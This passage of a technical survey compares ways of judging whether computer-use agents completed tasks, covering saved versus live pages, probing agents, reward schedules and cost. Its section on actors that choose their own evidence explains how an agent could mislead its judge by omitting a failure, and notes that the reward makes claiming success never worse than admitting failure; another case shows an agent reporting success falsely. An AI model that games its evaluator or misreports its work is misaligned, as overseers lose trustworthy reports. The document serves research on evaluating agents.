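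Gou and colleagues have an annotator open each blocked page, complete any test that the visitor is human, and replace the failed copy with the real page. Liu and colleagues add a verdict of *unverifiable* for groups whose links all failed only because of access problems, but a missing or fabricated link still makes the group incorrect. They publish two scores for each actor, one that gives no credit for unverifiable groups and one that counts them as correct. GPT-5.4 scores 54.23 and 58.85 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 38.51 and 50.15, so nearly 12 points depend on pages the judge could not read.

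### Live pages and saved copies

A page may still load but have changed since the agent read it. If a bookshop raises a book's price from $18.50 to $21 an hour after the run, a judge that opens the live page can't tell whether the price changed or the agent misread it. The book may also have sold out since the run. Even a judge that checks immediately may see a different price if it visits from another country or lacks the member account that gave the agent a discount.

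Researchers avoid part of the problem by excluding some tasks. Gou and colleagues exclude those whose answers change very quickly, such as exchange rates, and Liu and colleagues exclude those that need a login. Shi and colleagues leave shopping and travel out of the search tasks in *AJ-Bench* because links, prices and ratings change too quickly. The published agreement figures are therefore least informative about fast-changing pages.

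For the tasks that remain, Gou and colleagues collect the links from all the answers and save the text and screenshots of each page before judging begins. Repeat evaluations therefore use the same evidence, and the judge doesn't have to wait for pages to load. They describe the copies as the state of the pages when the actors answered, but the software can save a page only after it gets the link from the finished answer. A price can change in that interval, and the risk grows the longer the software takes to save the page.

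A saved copy also records only what one visitor saw, from one location and with one login, and it misses text behind a button unless the software opened it first. It cannot show whether the book is still in stock. A copy from the time of the run is better evidence than the live page for testing whether the actor reported its source faithfully, but the live page matters more if the user is about to buy the book.

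The best copy of a page for testing the actor's honesty is one saved while the actor reads it. Liu and colleagues' software records the page text that each actor's tools return, but the judge fetches the cited pages again to check the answer. Comparing the recorded text with the live page would show whether a price is wrong because the shop changed it or because the actor misreported it. If the recording shows $18.50 and the live page shows $21, the shop changed the price. If both show $21, the actor misreported it. Public archives can seldom replace such a recording because they may not have a copy of a product page from the right day.

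### What a supporting page cannot prove

If the user had asked for the cheapest hardback of *Middlemarch*, the judge could not confirm the answer from the cited page alone and would again have to search other shops. Liu and colleagues' judge does not run searches. Gou and colleagues mostly avoid such tasks, allowing words like "cheapest" or "list all" only if the answer can be checked against a fixed set of sources or a known answer. "The cheapest among these four shops" would qualify, because the judge could open four pages and compare the prices.

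Gou and colleagues also assume that a single page can settle each claim, and that one supporting page is enough even if another contradicts it. In the case of the two conflicting years, the judge accepted the answer because one of the cited pages agreed with it. The benchmark's scope excludes the credibility of sources. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that no current benchmark follows a claim through its citation and the supporting passage to the reliability of the source. A source's reliability hardly matters for the price of a book, since the shop that states the price also sets it. It matters more when an actor cites a shop's page for the claim that the shop's edition has the best translation, because the page may support the claim word for word and still be wrong.

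## Inspecting orders, messages, files and databases

Orders, bookings, sent messages, changed settings and saved files remain after an agent's run ends, so a judge can look for them directly. It can do this in four ways, which require different kinds of access.

| Route | What it can establish | Access it needs | Where it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing the account or application as a user would | What the service now displays to this user, such as an order or a sent message | The user's login, or the session the actor left open | Sites that block automated visitors, and facts the interface never displays |
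| Calling a programming interface or querying a database | The exact stored record, including fields that no page displays | A key from the service, or direct access to its database | The databases of nearly all commercial sites |
| Reading files and settings | Whether a file exists, what it contains, and which value a program will load when it next starts | Permission to read the machine's disk | Anything stored on another company's server |
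| Running code over what the other routes return | Counts, totals and exact matches across many records | A place to run the code, and data in a readable form | Evidence that exists only as an image, unless a tool can convert it to text |

On a commercial site, the judge can usually see only the user's own pages, though it can also run code on its own machine to process their text. On a test machine, researchers choose how much access to grant, and their choices sometimes differ. For the phone tasks in AndroidWorld, Cui and colleagues let their judge only view screenshots and operate the interface, because a phone doesn't normally offer a command line. Sun and colleagues ran the same benchmark with root access (unrestricted administrator rights), so their judge could read every record that the benchmark's own scripts could read. A judge would not have that access to a shop's servers and would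 rarely have it on a customer's phone.

### What the order page adds

Suppose a user asks for one hardback copy of *Middlemarch*, delivered to the office. The recording ends on a screen that shows "Thank you, your order is confirmed", an order number and a delivery estimate. The screen omits the item, quantity, address, payment status and time of the order, so the judge opens the order page to find them.

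| Field | What the order page shows | What the judge can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Item | *Middlemarch*, hardback | The actor ordered the right book |
| Quantity | 1 | This order is for one copy, but the list of orders may contain a second new one |
| Address | The user's home, which is the account's default | The run failed |
| Payment status | Pending | The shop has the order but may not have the money |
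| Time of order | Today's date, without an hour | The order fits the run, but so would one from earlier the same day |

The run fails because the address is wrong. If the address were right, the judge would still have to decide whether a pending payment counts as completing the task. An instruction to place an order would be complete at this point, but an instruction to buy the book might not be, since the bank could still refuse the card. The judge could check the payment again later or abstain. It could also tell whether the order is new by comparing the order number with a saved list of earlier ones.

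A judge can confirm that a message was sent by checking the Sent folder, which also shows the recipient and the time. The compose window shows only what the actor wrote. To confirm that the message arrived, the judge would need access to the recipient's mailbox, which it is likely to have only in a test environment.

### Persistent and volatile state

Sun and colleagues classify evidence on a live device as persistent, like a stored file, or volatile, like the current screen, depending on which tool the judge uses.

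Eleven of the 17 tools return persistent state. They list, search and read files, query databases, read system settings, and list installed applications. The other six return volatile state: a screenshot, a structured list of the elements on screen, the name of the current screen, reports from running system services, the clipboard, and the answer the actor submitted. The judge reads the clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen.

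The distinction matters most when an edit is visible but unsaved. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the user asked the actor to mirror a figure horizontally. The actor flipped it in GIMP, an image editor, and stopped with the save dialog still open. The judge found "Undo Flip Layer" in the editor's history and passed the run, reasoning that nobody had asked for the file to be saved, but the benchmark's script failed it. The undo history was good evidence that the flip had happened, but it would disappear when the editor closed. Sun and colleagues' rules would allow such evidence to support a check but never to confirm one.

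The screen can also show an out-of-date version of a file. In another of Shi, Wu and colleagues' cases, the task was to copy a column of customer numbers and pad each one with zeros to seven digits. The actor changed the spreadsheet file with a command, but the open window didn't refresh. A judge that saw only screenshots marked the run as failed. The re-checking judge marked it as passed after reading the file and finding that 76 had become 0000076 and that the other rows followed the same pattern.

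Some tasks need evidence from both the screen and stored files. One user wanted the playback controls in VLC, a media player, to stay hidden even after a restart. The final screenshot showed only that they were currently hidden. The judge tried to restart the player, but its clicks missed the close button. It then read the configuration file and found the minimal view setting switched on, which settled the question.

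For other tasks, the goal is itself a volatile state, such as a video playing in full-screen mode, and there may be no file to read. Even then, a screenshot isn't always the best evidence. In one such run, playback controls were visible over the video. The judge took this as a sign that the player was not in full-screen mode and marked a correct run as failed without making any probes. The benchmark's script had compared the window size with the screen size, which a judge with a command line could also have done.

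### ProRe: separating the judge from the agent that looks

Operating an unfamiliar application and weighing evidence are different skills, and a model may be good at only one of them. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. A general-purpose model, the *reasoner*, decides what evidence to look for and gives the verdict. A second agent, trained to operate phone interfaces, collects the evidence.

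The procedure has four steps:

1. The reasoner reads the instruction, works out what a successful result would look like, and writes a probing task of at most 20 words. For "take two photos", the task is to retrieve the newly taken photos. It can split a complicated check into several probing tasks.
2. After the actor stops, the probing agent carries out the task through the interface. It may take no more steps than the actor did.
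3. The system turns the actor's recording and the probing agent's observations into two sets of short claims, each tied to particular steps.
4. The reasoner discards any claim about something the probing agent itself caused, such as a file it saved by accident. It then marks where the two sets confirm, contradict or complement each other, and decides whether the actor succeeded.

In one example, the actor had to move a note called "shy_king_copy.md" from one folder to another. It did so and returned to the original folder, where a similarly named file, "final_shy_king_copy.md", was still on the screen. A trajectory judge mistook that file for the note and marked the run as a failure. The probing agent opened the destination folder and found the note there, which confirmed the actor's claim. The probing agent needed five steps, compared with the actor's 11.

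To test whether probing is easier than acting, Dai and colleagues gave both kinds of task to the same agent, V-Droid. On AndroidWorld, it completed 66.7% of probing tasks, averaging 6.2 steps, and 53.6% of tasks that required a change, averaging 14.7 steps. On AndroidLab, another set of phone tasks, it completed 65.9% of probing tasks and 27.5% of those that required a change. The agent still failed about a third of the probing tasks in each set.

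They showed how much this matters by adding the system's parts one at a time and comparing the verdicts on AndroidWorld with the benchmark's labels.

| Parts in use | Agreement | Failed runs passed, as a share of all runs | Successful runs failed, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probing | 88.8% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Probing tasks from a simple generic prompt | 89.5% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Probing tasks written by the reasoner | 91.4% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
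| Reasoner's tasks, with claims compared | 93.1% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| As above, with repeated rounds of probing | 94.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Probing with a generic prompt hardly changed the total number of errors, because it removed about two thirds of the false positives but more than doubled the number of successful runs that the judge marked as failures. Better probing tasks helped a little, and comparing the claims then halved the wrongful failures but added a few false positives. Much of the benefit therefore came from how the reasoner combined the new observations with the recording.

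The probing agent also has to be competent, because a poor one can make the system less accurate than no probing at all. With UI-TARS-72B or Qwen3-VL-4B in that role, the system agreed with the labels on about 86% of runs, compared with 88.8% without probing.

Averaged over three actors, the standard system reached 93.7% agreement, against 88.4% for the best trajectory judge tested. The gain varied by benchmark: 5.2 points on AndroidWorld, 3.0 on MobileAgentBench and 1.5 on AndroidLab. Dai and colleagues also ran small tests on a desktop machine, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the probing agent. ProRe gave the right verdict on 92 of 100 general desktop tasks, compared with 88 for the best trajectory judge. On 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, ProRe scored 93.5% and the best trajectory judge 87.0%, a difference of only three verdicts.

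Cui and colleagues object that ProRe's reasoner writes its probing tasks without seeing the recording or the device, so it may send the agent to look for something that doesn't exist. One of Dai and colleagues' published examples appears to have this fault. The actor had to read transactions from a text file in Markor, a note-taking application, and enter some of them in a separate expense application. The probing task is to find the transactions in "the pro expense file in Markor", which confuses the source with the destination. In another example, the instruction is "Take one photo" and the probing task is to find the most recent photo in the gallery, which could be an old one.

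### The Interactive Reward Agent

Shi, Wu and colleagues use one model for both jobs. Their Interactive Reward Agent receives the instruction, one screenshot from before the run and one from after, and access to the machine in its final state. It doesn't receive the steps in between.

The judge first proposes conditions that must hold if the task is complete. It then takes each condition in turn, chooses a tool, reads the result, and decides whether it needs more evidence. A condition scores 1 only if the judge finds explicit evidence for it, and otherwise 0. With N conditions and a score of yᵢ for condition i, the reward is their average:

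r = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

The run counts as a success if the reward r is greater than 0.8. With five conditions or fewer, the run fails if any condition is unmet. With six, a run that misses one condition still passes, because its reward is 5/6, or about 0.83. A judge that split the *Middlemarch* order into six equally weighted conditions could therefore pass an order sent to the wrong address, an error that Sun and colleagues' hard checks prevent.

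The judge has three groups of tools. System tools run commands, read files and list the elements on screen. Application tools extract the contents of documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Interface tools click, type and scroll. The judge is prompted to use the screenshots for anything visible, the application tools for application state, and commands or files for hidden state, and to operate the interface only as a last resort.

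Models differ in how closely they follow this order. GPT-5.5 made 2.34 tool calls per task on average, of which 83.4% were commands and 6.4% operated the interface. Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, made 7.31 calls, and half of them operated the interface. Neither used the special document tools much, since a general command could usually read the same file.

Confirming that something is gone can take a lot of searching, as one run shows. A user complained that Chrome opened "funbrain.com" whenever it started. The screenshots from before and after the run looked the same. The judge first looked for Chrome's settings under the wrong user name, then found the right profile and saw no mention of the site. A company policy or an altered desktop shortcut can also make a browser open a page, so the judge checked both, searched the remaining configuration files for the site's name, and then passed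 the run.

In another run, the judge had to use the interface. The actor had to copy a price from a photographed receipt into a document. A command showed that the document contained "15", but the machine had no software for reading text from images, so the judge opened the receipt in an image viewer, zoomed in, and saw a unit price of 15.00.

To measure accuracy, Shi, Wu and colleagues built GUI-RewardBench, a set of 321 runs on an Ubuntu desktop. They replayed each run three times and kept only those that ended in a stable state. In 192 tasks the judge has to inspect an output file, and in 89 it has to find a hidden setting. Only 40 can usually be settled from the screen, so the set favours a judge that can read files.

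With GPT-5.5, the Interactive Reward Agent agreed with the scripts on 86.9% of runs. The same model reached 78.5% when given only the two screenshots, and the best of four earlier screenshot judges reached 78.8%. Most of the improvement over that earlier judge was in recall, which rose from 65.5% to 77.6%. Precision was similar, at 93.7% and 92.6%.

The labels behind these figures differ. The researchers ran the scripts after each judge had finished, and counted 152 successful runs after the Interactive Reward Agent with GPT-5.5 but 171 after the screenshot judges. Shi, Wu and colleagues explain that judges that interact with a machine can alter it. The eight-point difference therefore measures the benefit only approximately.

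They also tried a version that could operate the interface but had no other tools and no fixed procedure for proposing and testing conditions. Both GPT models did better with it than with screenshots alone. Qwen3.6 became more precise, but its recall dropped sharply. Like ProRe with its generic prompt, it seems to have concluded that the agent had failed when it couldn't find evidence. The full system reversed the drop in recall.

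On 100 newly generated tasks, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 94 runs. It passed 23 of the 29 successful runs and none of the 71 failed ones. A judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with the reviewers on 71 runs.

Shi, Wu and colleagues then used the judge to train an actor. After training on tasks from OSWorld, the actor completed 34.0% of the benchmark when the judge supplied the rewards and 34.9% when the scripts did. Training on generated tasks gave 33.5%, and this result matters most in practice because those tasks had no scripts. The paper reports one result for each setting, so differences this small could be due to chance.

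### What each route adds

Cui and colleagues measured the value of their judge's tools by removing them. The full system can look up earlier screenshots, run shell commands and Python code, and operate the computer directly. For each of two actors, they compared its verdicts with the script labels on 361 desktop runs from OSWorld-Verified.

| Tools available to the judge | Agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as actor | Agreement, UI-TARS-1.5-7B as actor |
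|---|---|---|
| All four | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| No shell or Python | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| No earlier screenshots | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| No direct computer use | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| No interaction with the machine | 78.5% | 79.2% |

With Claude as the actor, the judge gave about four fewer correct verdicts without the shell and Python, and about 13 fewer without direct control of the computer. This is compatible with GPT-5.5 relying almost entirely on commands in the Interactive Reward Agent, because removing a tool measures only what the remaining tools can't replace. A judge without a command line can still open a saved document in its application, although it takes longer, with the average rising from 17.4 steps to 19.7. It may be harder to tell how a slide looks or what options a dialog offers with only a command line.

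Errors in the labels limit how finely anyone can rank the tools. The scripts had wrongly failed at least 34 of Claude's runs, and only four verdicts separate the first two rows. The evidence for direct computer use is stronger, since removing it lowered the score by several points with both actors.

Sun and colleagues ran the opposite comparison on AndroidWorld. They first restricted their judge to the interface, then added tools that read files, databases and settings. Recall rose from 57.6% to 87.9%, and the share of runs on which the judge gave a definite verdict rose from 45% to 82%. The published rates imply the following counts for the 74 runs:

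| Outcome | Interface only | Interface and code |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs passed | 19 | 29 |
| Successful runs failed | 1 | 0 |
| Failed runs passed | 3 | 3 |
| Failed runs failed | 10 | 29 |
| Abstentions | 41 | 13 |

Adding the code tools replaced abstentions with correct verdicts, while false positives stayed at three. Sun and colleagues report that each additional correct verdict relied on reading a file or an application's stored data. In one case, the task was to queue songs in a particular order. The judge confirmed the order from the music player's database, while a screenshot judge and an automatically generated script both marked the run as a failure.

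A judge that sees only the interface doesn't have to abstain this often. On the same benchmark, Cui and colleagues' judge had no access to files or databases, yet its verdicts matched the scripts' on 93.1% of Claude's runs. The two judges used different models and assessed different actors, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Sun and colleagues' rules also make it hard to confirm a check from the screen alone, so some of the benefit they measured may come from satisfying those rules rather than from finding facts missing from the interface.

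Giving screenshots to a judge that relies on code can also help. On a harder selection of AndroidWorld runs, Sun and colleagues combined several passes that used code and structured data with one that could also view screenshots and image files. Agreement and the share of definite verdicts both rose to 87%. The image pass also helped when they kept the total number of passes the same, so the improvement didn't come only from checking more often.

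## Deciding when to look further and what it costs

Inspecting a site or machine takes time and computing power, and many runs don't need it. If the last screenshot of the book purchase shows a declined card and a full basket, the order page is unlikely to add anything, but if it shows only "Thank you", the verdict may depend on the order page. The judge has to tell these cases apart before seeing the extra evidence.

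### The three stages of VAGEN

Cui and colleagues handle this choice with written instructions. Their judge, VAGEN, starts with the cheapest evidence and stops as soon as it considers the evidence sufficient:

1. It reads the instruction, the last screenshot and a summary of the actor's operations. It uses no tools at this stage.
2. If the result is still unclear, it opens earlier screenshots from the steps that look most relevant in the summary.
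3. If those don't settle the result either, it probes the machine. The prompt tells it to prefer shell commands or Python code to operating the interface.

VAGEN can take up to 30 steps, and it rates its confidence in its verdict as low, medium or high. Its weak point is the decision to stop. If the last screenshot looks convincing, the model gives its verdict in the first stage and can miss, for example, that the actor didn't save the file.

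One published case goes through all three stages. A user asked the actor to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. The actor opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The actor reported success anyway. VAGEN opened the screenshots from before and after the click, but neither showed whether the switch had moved. It then looked at the live desktop, where it opened the wrong menu before finding the right panel and seeing that the switch was off. It ran three shell commands to confirm this before marking the run as failed.

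The whole check took ten steps. The prompt recommends trying commands first, and a single command that read the setting might have been enough, but the judge used the interface. The stages exist only as instructions in a prompt, so nothing forces the model to follow them.

The instructions still help. Without them, VAGEN's agreement with the test scripts on OSWorld-Verified fell by 2.3 points for runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.5 points for runs by the weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B, or eight to nine verdicts out of 361. With the instructions, VAGEN looked at fewer images for both actors. It also took two fewer steps per run for the weaker actor, but slightly more for Claude (17.4 with them, 16.7 without).

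### What the cost figures count

Cui and colleagues compare VAGEN with ProRe, which sends a separate agent to gather evidence, and with ZeroGUI, a trajectory judge that received at most the last 15 screenshots in this test. The figures below are averages per verdict on Claude's desktop runs. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Judge | Steps | Images received | Tokens written | Agreement with scripts |
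|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | None | 14.1 | 832 | 77.2% |
| VAGEN, recording only | 6.4 | 5.4 | 532 | 78.5% |
| VAGEN | 17.4 | 11.9 | 1,218 | 83.1% |
| ProRe | 25.2 | 24.2 | 1,923 | 80.2% |

VAGEN costs less than ProRe on every measure. Against ZeroGUI, it receives fewer images but writes about 46% more tokens.

The second row shows VAGEN without the tools for inspecting the machine. It slightly outscored ZeroGUI with well under half the images, because it could choose which screenshots to open. Adding the tools raised agreement by 4.6 points and took 11 more steps per run, or roughly 240 extra steps for each additional correct verdict. Whether the extra steps are worthwhile depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict.

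The table doesn't count the text that the judge reads. It may also undercount images, because a judge that works in steps usually resends its recent screenshots to the model at every step. VAGEN keeps up to ten of them, while a judge like ZeroGUI can send its screenshots together. If the table counts each screenshot only once, VAGEN may process more images in total than ZeroGUI, even though VAGEN's figure is lower.

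Waiting time is also missing. Each click needs a decision from the model, a response from the application and a new screenshot. Meanwhile, the machine has to stay as the actor left it, so no other run can use it. ZeroGUI needs only the saved images, so the next run can start on the machine at once.

Sun and colleagues report token use and times for their judge, which mostly reads files and databases. On AndroidWorld, the judge used 39,200 tokens and took 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for an automatically generated test script. Restoring the phone's saved state takes about 15 seconds.

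The judge took roughly 100 seconds on average to reach a verdict. It spent about half of that time writing the small programs that carry out the checks, about a third evaluating their results, and under ten seconds inspecting the applications and running the probes on the device. A faster phone would therefore save little time. Sun and colleagues note that the judge can reuse the programs when an actor repeats the same task. If it wrote them once for 16 runs, the writing time would fall from about 50 seconds to about three per run, and the average verdict would take about 53 seconds. A judge that clicks through an interface has no such programs to reuse, and its time probably divides differently.

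### A judge trained to choose its checks

Wang and colleagues train a judge to decide what to check and when to stop, because they found that larger prompted models did little better than small ones. The Judge, one of the system's two parts, is a small model with 4 billion parameters in the main version. It receives the actor's action history and most recent screenshots, writes three to five checks, and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The run counts as a success if every check is satisfied and as a failure if any is violated.

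Otherwise, the Judge can send the unresolved checks to the Probe, the model that operates the interface. It can call the Probe at most twice, for up to 15 steps each time. Training changes only the Judge and leaves the Probe's parameters frozen, so the researchers can attribute differences in the results to the Judge's decisions.

The task that requires notes on every slide of a presentation shows how much those decisions matter. When GPT-5.4 acted as the Judge without training, it had the Probe compare all the slides with the planned remarks. The Probe kept scrolling, and the Judge never reached a verdict. The trained Judge had the Probe look for a slide without notes. The Probe found one, and the Judge marked the run as failed.

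Suppose a presentation has n slides, m of them lack notes, and the gaps are in random positions. A Probe that checks the slides in order will find the first gap after (n + 1)/(m + 1) slides on average. With 20 slides and three gaps, it can stop after about five slides instead of checking all 20. If there are no gaps, it has to check all 20 either way. Stopping at the first gap therefore saves checks only on failed runs, and it saves the most when many slides lack notes.

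The Judge first learned to reproduce about 1,270 records of a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, judging OSWorld runs by four actors. The researchers kept only records in which the final verdict matched the benchmark's script, so some may contain poor checks that happened to end in the right answer.

### Why each terminal state allows only one attempt

After the examples came reinforcement learning, on 280 OSWorld tasks. Here the Judge practised on live machines and earned a reward for each verdict.

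Researchers can compare an actor's attempts at the same task because they can reset the machine to the start each time. The Judge instead starts from the terminal state, which one particular run produced. Wang and colleagues let the Judge try each terminal state only once, for these reasons:

- Repeating the actor's actions may lead to a different state.
- Matching screenshots can't prove that the state is the same, because unsaved edits or other hidden state may differ.
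- The Probe's own actions change the state, so a second attempt would not start where the first did.

They therefore compare attempts on different terminal states. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which measures how its reward r compares with the others in the same training batch:

A = (r − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here μ and σ² are the average and variance of the rewards in the batch, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the text the Judge wrote in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. In a batch of four attempts with rewards of 1.0, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.7, the average is 0.175, and the advantages are about 1.18, 0.75, −0.68 and −1.25.

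Comparing attempts across states has a drawback, because some states are easier to judge than others. An attempt with a reward of 1.0 may have used a good strategy, or the failure may have been so obvious that any strategy would have caught it. Comparing several attempts on the same state would distinguish these cases. When the attempts come from different states, the differences in difficulty have to average out over many batches.

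A judge can make more than one attempt on machines that support snapshots. Sun and colleagues save the phone's terminal state and run several passes of their judge on identical copies of it. Cui and colleagues consider this too slow and storage-intensive for repeated judging on desktop machines. Limiting the judge to one attempt on those machines is therefore a choice to save time and storage. On a live shop the limit is unavoidable, because nobody outside the company can restore the state of its servers.

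### The price of a probe

With one attempt per state, nothing shows whether the Judge could have reached the same verdict without the Probe. Wang and colleagues therefore build a price for probing into the reward:

| Verdict | Without probing | With probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or unusable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

This schedule implies a rule for when to probe. Let p₀ be the Judge's chance of being right about a particular run if it rules immediately, and p₁ its chance of being right if it probes first. Assume that it reaches a verdict either way. The expected rewards are:

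Without probing: 1.0 × p₀ − 0.7 × (1 − p₀) = 1.7p₀ − 0.7

With probing: 0.7 × p₁ − 0.3 × (1 − p₁) = p₁ − 0.3

Probing pays when the second is larger, which means p₁ > 1.7p₀ − 0.4.

| Chance of being right without probing | Chance needed with probing |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | Above 0.45 |
| 0.60 | Above 0.62 |
| 0.70 | Above 0.79 |
| 0.80 | Above 0.96 |
| 0.85 | Probing never pays |

When the Judge's confidence is 0.6, probing is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by just over two percentage points. The required gain grows with confidence, and above about 0.82 even a probe that guarantees the right answer earns less than an immediate verdict. Below about 0.57, probing is worthwhile even if it makes the verdict slightly less accurate, because the penalty for a wrong verdict after probing is only 0.3.

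Probing is less attractive when it might end without a verdict. If a probed attempt has a chance u of ending this way, its expected reward falls by 0.7u. When u is 10%, the share of attempts that end correctly must be seven percentage points higher for probing to be worthwhile. This gives the Judge a reason to write checks that the Probe can settle.

The schedule has some drawbacks for anyone who uses the Judge to train an actor. A Judge that is 85% sure has no incentive to look further, although it will be wrong on about one such run in seven. The reward also penalises a false positive no more than a missed success. The penalty for probing is the same for one step as for 30, so it encourages the Judge to probe on fewer runs but not to keep each probe short.

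Developers can move these limits by changing the reward values. If a correct verdict after probing earned +0.9 instead of +0.7, a perfectly reliable probe would be worth using up to a p₀ of about 0.94. The Judge would then probe more often, which would raise the average cost of a verdict.

### What the training changed

Wang and colleagues tested the Judge on 414 OSWorld runs, with four trials of each.

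| Version of the 4-billion-parameter Judge | Calls to the Probe allowed | Agreement with scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 2 | 73.73% |
| After learning from examples | 2 | 79.41% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2 | 82.00% |
| After reinforcement learning, probing disabled | 0 | 74.09% |

About two thirds of the improvement came from imitating the larger model's examples. Reinforcement learning added 2.59 points, or about 11 of the 414 runs, and mainly improved verdicts where the Judge used the Probe.

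The last row suggests that live evidence added nearly eight points, most of them with the first call. However, this Judge had learned to answer "uncertain" when it needed more evidence, and "uncertain" never matches a script's label. With probing disabled, it could not resolve those cases. A judge trained to rule from the recording alone might have guessed some of them correctly, so the eight points probably overstate the value of live evidence.

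The test set also favours stable runs. The researchers replayed the actor's actions to give each trial a fresh terminal state, and kept a run only if six replays produced the same outcome and nearly identical final screenshots. These figures therefore provide little evidence about runs that end differently each time, which are the hardest to reproduce in training.

The trained Judge used 47.6% to 59.8% fewer Probe tokens, depending on the benchmark, than GPT-5.4 with two example checklists in its prompt. On OSWorld the reduction was 56.9%. These percentages exclude the Judge's own input and output tokens, and a run in which the Judge never calls the Probe counts as zero.

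Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that models divide text into tokens differently and that prices per token vary enormously. They add that including the Judge would widen their advantage over GPT-5.4. That is plausible if cost is measured in money, since a small model on the researchers' own hardware is much cheaper to run. The argument doesn't apply to their comparison with VAGEN, whose entire procedure is counted because it has no separate Probe.

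A smaller Probe could further reduce the compute needed. Agreement was 82.73% with a 9-billion-parameter Probe and 82.07% with a 4-billion-parameter one, and the differences from the original 35-billion-parameter Probe were within the range of chance. Dai and colleagues found that ProRe performed worse with a poor probing agent than with no probing at all, so this result may depend on using Probes from the same family and a Judge that directs their checks.

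### The cost over a whole training run

A few extra steps per verdict matter little in a benchmark with a few hundred tasks, but they add up in training, which requires many more verdicts. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,000 tasks with 16 runs of each, so one pass through the tasks required 96,000 verdicts. VAGEN had averaged 15.3 steps per verdict when judging this model's benchmark runs. At about 15 steps per verdict, one training pass needs roughly 1.4 million judge steps.

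At the benchmark averages for this actor, VAGEN would also receive about a million screenshots and generate about 106 million tokens. ZeroGUI would generate about 85 million tokens and take no steps on a machine. The difference in tokens is modest compared with the 1.4 million actions that VAGEN has to wait for.

Cui and colleagues don't report the time per verdict. If each verdict took the 97 seconds that Sun and colleagues measured on their phone emulator, 96,000 verdicts would take about 2,600 machine-hours, or 26 hours on 100 machines. The time for a desktop judge could be quite different, but the estimate shows why researchers try to avoid unnecessary probes.

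Wang and colleagues recorded a probe rate of only 4.28% while the trained Judge supplied the rewards for an actor on OSWorld tasks. If the same share of the 96,000 runs needed probing and every probe used all 30 permitted steps, the total would be about 123,000 steps, less than a tenth of VAGEN's. During that training, the system mostly worked as a trajectory judge, deciding the great majority of rewards from the recording alone.

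### Letting the actor collect the evidence

The actor can also save steps by gathering the proof before it stops. It is already logged in, has the application open, and has the location of the saved file. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin et al., 2025) trains actors to do this on Android phones. The judge then doesn't need the full recording or access to the phone.

The actor submits the numbers of selected steps from its own history, and software retrieves the action and the resulting screen for each. The actor can choose which screens the judge sees but can't rewrite them. It can't describe its success instead because, as Cai and colleagues point out, it has an incentive to leave out its failures.

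If the history contains no good evidence, the actor may take extra actions to create some. For instance, when it installs a browser extension, the confirmation dialog disappears after the last click, but that doesn't prove the browser loaded the extension. The actor can look for the new icon in the toolbar and submit that screen. For the book purchase, it would open the order page after paying.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model, judges the submission three times and passes the run if it finds the task complete at least twice. It is instructed to assume that anything the evidence doesn't show didn't happen. The actor earns 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 if the judge accepts that the task is complete. The actor loses 1.0 if its output breaks the required format. A penalty on long submissions keeps the actor from overwhelming the judge. By the end of training, the actors submitted about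 1.5 pieces of evidence on average.

The actor being judged selects the evidence, so the selection may mislead even if each screen is genuine. An actor that accidentally placed the order for *Middlemarch* twice could submit the confirmation page of one order and leave out the other. The judge would see the right title and a quantity of one, with no sign that anything was missing. The rule about missing evidence helps only if the judge demands proof that there was no second order.

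The reward doesn't discourage this. An actor that has failed and admits it gets 0.2 if it gives relevant evidence of the failure. If it instead claims success with relevant evidence that has a chance q of fooling the judge, it gets 0.2 + 0.8q on average, so claiming success is never worse and usually better. A penalty for false claims would change the calculation, but the judge could apply it only to the false claims it detects.

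Short submissions also suit some tasks better than others. One screen can prove that dark mode is on, but showing that every slide in a 20-slide deck has notes would take 20 screens, and the length penalty discourages the actor from submitting that many.

The training produced better actors. Qwen3-8B, for example, completed 10.14% of 138 AndroidLab tasks with prompting alone, 26.81% after learning from examples and 36.23% after reinforcement learning. Another language model scored the tasks by reading the full recordings. These scores don't measure how often the judge of the selected evidence was right. Cai and colleagues tested only on this benchmark, and the actors worked from a text description of the screen, not images.

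### Searching only the recording

A judge can also probe less if it makes better use of the recording. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an experiment on long recordings in which the judge always received the decisive screenshot, along with a varying number of other screenshots from the same run. Accuracy fell as more were added. Meaningless images of the same total length did not cause this drop, so the problem seems to be distraction by similar screens and not length alone.

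Their judge therefore looks at no more than two screenshots at a time. One model with 9 billion parameters plays four roles:

- *Condense* compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes the change in a few lines.
- *Ground* identifies the button or field that each click hit.
- *Seek* reads the resulting text timeline. It either gives a verdict or picks one screenshot and asks a question about it.
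- *Analyze* answers that question from that screenshot alone.

Seek can do this for up to eight rounds. For the book purchase, it might find in the timeline that the actor reached a basket page at step 12, then request the quantity shown on that page. This resembles VAGEN's second stage, except that separate roles search and read the images.

For a run with 52 images, SeekJudge's largest single request to the model was about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge, two other trajectory judges. Across 43 test cases, SeekJudge was also the cheapest judge at every recording length. Codex, a general-purpose agent running on GPT-5.5, cost about a hundred times as much.

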